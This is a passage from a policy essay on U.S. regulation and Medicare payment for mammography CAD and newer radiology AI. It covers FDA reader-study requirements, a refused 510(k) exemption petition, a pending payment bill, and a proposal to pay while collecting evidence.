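The critics' demands would take effect at different times, and each might have changed a different part of CAD's history:

| Demand | What it might have changed for CAD |
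|---|---|
| Test readers and software together before approval | R2 would have had to show that radiologists acted on correct marks |
| Show better outcomes before payment | Medicare would not have paid extra in 2001 |
| Monitor results after sale | The rise in recalls at film clinics might have come to light before 2007 |
| Make payment depend on results | The separate fee might have ended after the 2007 or 2011 study |

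The last of these might have saved the most money, since the fee continued for ten years after Fenton's first study. UCLA Health estimates that CAD's unnecessary costs had reached more than $400 million a year by 2018. This is presumably a national total, since Medicare paid about $100 million in CAD fees in 2008.

### What the FDA requires now

American law sorts medical devices into three classes. Mammography CAD began in class III, the strictest, which requires premarket approval. The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved it to class II, along with software that detects tooth decay, breast lesions on ultrasound and lung nodules on X-rays. The maker of a class II device files a premarket notification, called a 510(k), to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. It must also meet "special controls" written for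 that type of device.

One of these controls is close to what the critics wanted. It requires the company to submit test results showing that the device improves readers' performance when they use it as instructed, so a high detection rate for the software alone is not enough.

The FDA's nonbinding 2022 guidance describes how to produce such results. In the usual design, several readers interpret the same cases with and without the software. If readers see the software's marks from the start, the two readings should be at least four weeks apart so that readers don't remember the cases. The FDA recommends including a measure such as the AUC in the main analysis, with sensitivity and specificity alongside it.

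The guidance allows companies to enrich the test set with cancers, but warns that this will probably change how readers perform. It allows enrichment because cancers are rare in ordinary screening. Collecting the 150 cancers in one of Elodia Cole's test sets that way would require screening about 30,000 women.

Some of this advice could still allow approval of a product like CAD. For second-reader software, the FDA accepts a study in which readers see the marks immediately after an unaided reading. Freer and Ulissey used that design in Texas, and it can hardly detect a loss in reader performance. The guidance also advises against choosing cases based on how the software performs on them. That keeps the test set representative, but a good product will then miss few of the cancers in it, so the study will provide little evidence of how readers perform when the software fails. Companies could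 at least report results separately for the cancers the software missed, since they already have the data.

Elmore and Lee objected that a company could also get clearance by showing that new software was no worse than CAD. Under the guidance, a direct comparison with an earlier detection product is generally appropriate for showing equivalence. If the earlier product didn't help radiologists, matching it proves very little. The requirement to show improved reader performance should prevent the worst cases if the FDA insists on a comparison with unaided readers.

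This guidance doesn't cover newer products that both mark a spot and assess how suspicious it is. The FDA puts them in a separate class II category, which also requires a 510(k), according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground*.

### Why the FDA did not ask for data after sale

Before the 2020 order, a commenter asked the FDA to require data on how the software performed in clinical use, periodic retraining of clinicians and formal quality checks. The FDA declined all three. It had regulated such software for nearly 20 years without requiring studies after the products went on sale, and had seen no sign that they were needed. In the previous ten years it had received no reports of problems with these devices. It had classified one recall, of a product distributed without approval.

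The absence of reports was a poor test of whether CAD caused harm. Fenton's 2011 study and Lehman's 2015 study both appeared during the years without reports. People generally report a device when it malfunctions or injures someone, and nobody reports that a radiologist recalled 25 extra women over 18 months. A reporting system can therefore miss this kind of harm completely, however long it runs.

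The FDA can still order a company to monitor a class II device after sale, and it may ask for more in future, at least for some products. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on monitoring after sale as well as testing beforehand.

### The petition to skip premarket review

Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, petitioned the FDA to reduce the requirements before sale for detection, diagnosis and triage software (triage means sorting cases by urgency). Under its proposal, a company that already had one clearance of a suitable kind could sell further products without a new 510(k) (FDA, 2025). In return, the company would have to monitor its products after sale, train users and disclose more about the software. The existing special controls would still apply.

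The FDA received the petition on 22 October 2025 and refused it on 1 April 2026, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. By law, such a petition succeeds automatically if the FDA doesn't respond within 180 days, and the refusal came 19 days before that deadline.

Most of the comments opposed the exemption. The radiologists' society RSNA pointed out that it would cover new products as well as small changes to old ones, and that most imaging AI had been trained on stored data without trials in practice. The American College of Radiology took a middle position. It set conditions for any exemption, including narrower eligibility and more direct FDA oversight, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*.

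Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that, for one type of detection or diagnosis software, the FDA had put every application over several years on hold. Each hold was partly due to problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the companies already had a clearance, so earlier success was a weak guide to how a company's next product would fare.

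The petition had also argued that radiologists would readily notice any change in the software that affected safety. The FDA disagreed, noting that in mammography a physician often cannot tell a correct mark from a false one without a biopsy. This also undermines the FDA's own reasoning in 2020, because ten years without complaints is little reassurance if users can't tell when a mark is wrong.

The FDA recommended predetermined change control plans for companies that update their software often. A company describes which changes it intends to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA clears the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. New products still need a 510(k). For example, Hall (2026) reports in *Mammography News* that in November 2026 the FDA cleared Mammo Risk, which estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from her images.

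### Who pays now

Medicare's mammography fee now includes CAD, so clinics can't bill for it separately. New billing codes for other AI services don't guarantee payment, because a code only identifies a service and each insurer decides whether to pay for it.

Some clinics charge women directly. Andrews's *Mammography AI Can Cost Patients Extra. Is It Worth It?* describes a Manhattan clinic that offered an AI analysis for $40, which insurance did not cover. The New Jersey clinic mentioned earlier charged uninsured women almost the same for CAD in 2002. If AI finds 0.7 extra cancers per 1,000 women, as it did for South Korean specialists, a $40 fee comes to about $58,000 for each extra cancer found. If it finds 5% more than the usual five per 1,000, the cost is $160,000. Both figures leave out follow-up tests, and a woman deciding whether to pay cannot know which is more accurate.

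The cost of follow-up is also moving from women to insurers. Since January 2026, health plans subject to the Affordable Care Act have had to cover recommended follow-up breast imaging without charging the patient, according to AJMC's *AI in Breast Cancer Care Outpaces Coverage and Guidelines* (2026). This helps women who need the tests, and it gives insurers a stronger reason to ask whether a product raises recalls.

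The *Health Tech Investment Act* (2025), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would have Medicare pay separately for many AI services. Three senators introduced it on 9 April 2025, and a House version followed on 20 November. In June 2026 the Senate bill was still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *Health Tech Investment Act*. Both will lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

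The bill would place AI services in a payment category for new technology for at least five years, according to AuntMinnie's *Support builds for medical AI reimbursement bill*. Medicare would base the payment on costs that manufacturers submit. Sidley's *Medicare Reimbursement Pathway for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that, to qualify, a service must use software that the FDA has cleared or approved and that produces results for diagnosis or treatment. The category is part of Medicare's payment system for hospital outpatient care, so it would not cover private offices, which used CAD even more than hospitals did.

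This is uncomfortably similar to what happened with CAD. In 2000 Congress also wrote payment for a type of software into law, and FDA clearance served as evidence that the software was worth buying, though it was never meant to show that. The five-year term is an improvement, but it is a minimum, and manufacturers' costs are an odd basis for a price when nobody yet knows the benefit.

### The case against waiting

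Supporters of the bill argue that unpredictable payment keeps useful tools from patients, especially those on Medicare. Representative Jay Obernolte, a backer, told DOTmed that payment systems had not kept pace with the technology. ACS CAN, the American Cancer Society's advocacy organisation, adds that Medicare's officials often cannot act alone. If a device does not fit an existing benefit category, they need Congress to change the law. So a vote in Congress does not in itself show that manufacturers have bypassed the proper process.

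Good evidence is also slow and expensive to gather. The table shows roughly how large a study must be to have an 80% chance of detecting the stated effect. It assumes that radiologists find five cancers per 1,000 women without the software and that another 0.7 per 1,000 appear within a year.

| Question | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Do readers do better in a test? | A few hundred selected mammograms |
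| Do radiologists find 14% more cancers in practice? | 340,000 mammograms |
| Do cancers diagnosed within a year of a clear screen fall by 20%? | 1 million mammograms |

No manufacturer is likely to run the largest of these, and certainly not for each version of its software. Carey reports that the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025. If each had needed a trial that cost as much as PRISM, the $16 million American trial now under way, the total would have been about $4 billion. Trials from other countries could supply some of the evidence, but their results may not apply in the United States. Constance Lehman told KFF Health News that nobody could say whether the results of Sweden's MASAI trial would hold there.

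Waiting for more evidence also delays the detection of some cancers. If a product does find 0.7 more cancers per 1,000 mammograms, radiologists who read a million mammograms without it will miss 700 cancers they would have found with it, although some of those would do no harm.

Whether to wait depends on how likely the product is to work, and on how long a useless one would keep its payment. Suppose a trial takes four years and gives the right answer. Let *B* be the yearly benefit of a product that works, *H* the yearly harm of one that doesn't (in needless recalls and wasted money), and *T* the number of years before payment for a useless product ends. Paying at once is the better choice if the chance that the product works is greater than:

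*T* × *H* / (*T* × *H* + 4 × *B*)

Medicare's separate fee for CAD lasted about 16 years. The table compares that with a payment that ends after five.

| | Useless product paid for 16 years | Useless product paid for 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit equal to yearly harm | 80% | 56% |
| Yearly benefit five times yearly harm | 44% | 20% |

Reasonable people will disagree about how many needless recalls are worth accepting to find one cancer earlier, so the percentages are only illustrations. But whatever number they choose, a firm end date makes early payment much easier to justify. The case for early payment is also stronger for today's AI than it was for CAD, because there is much better reason to think it works.

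### Payment on condition that the evidence arrives

Elmore and Lee proposed a middle course called coverage with evidence development, in which Medicare pays for a technology and periodically reviews the payment while researchers collect data on outcomes. Supporters of the Health Tech Investment Act make a related argument that the Act's five-year period is meant to allow enough data to accumulate, according to TechNation.

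CAD's history suggests that this argument is partly right. Fenton's and Lehman's groups could study CAD in hundreds of thousands of women because payment had led so many clinics to adopt it. But they relied on federally funded registries that existed for other reasons, and the payment carried no obligation to act on their findings. CAD also became so widespread that few clinics were without it, which made a fair comparison harder.

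A better scheme would deliberately keep a comparison group. Medicare could pay for AI on randomly chosen mammograms at participating clinics, as PRISM does with its own funding, or start paying clinics in a random order. Judging by the claims Rao and colleagues counted, traditional Medicare covered about 5.8 million screening mammograms in 2008. Comparing 500,000 mammograms with AI to 500,000 without would require about a sixth of that year's total. At CAD's old fee of $19.13, paying for the AI group would cost less than $10 million. Medicare could therefore answer the question about missed cancers that a manufacturer can't.

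Some of the data already exist, because Fenton's 2013 study linked Medicare claims to cancer registries. Clinics would also need to record what the software marked and each reader's decisions before and after seeing its output. The same comparison could include new versions of the software as they came out. The main limitation is that most women on Medicare are over 65, so the results might not apply to younger women with denser breasts.

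Stopping payment is the harder problem, because clinics that have bought the software and the companies that sell it will want the payment to continue. Congress never voted to end CAD's fee, so it continued even after several unfavourable studies. The safest arrangement is for payment to end automatically on a fixed date unless the results meet a target that Medicare set at the start.

Such a scheme would also allow the FDA to keep its requirements before sale fairly modest. A reader study that reports losses as well as gains is a reasonable requirement for letting a few clinics try a product. It is not enough evidence to justify using the product on millions of women, and use on that scale usually results from the decision to pay for it.
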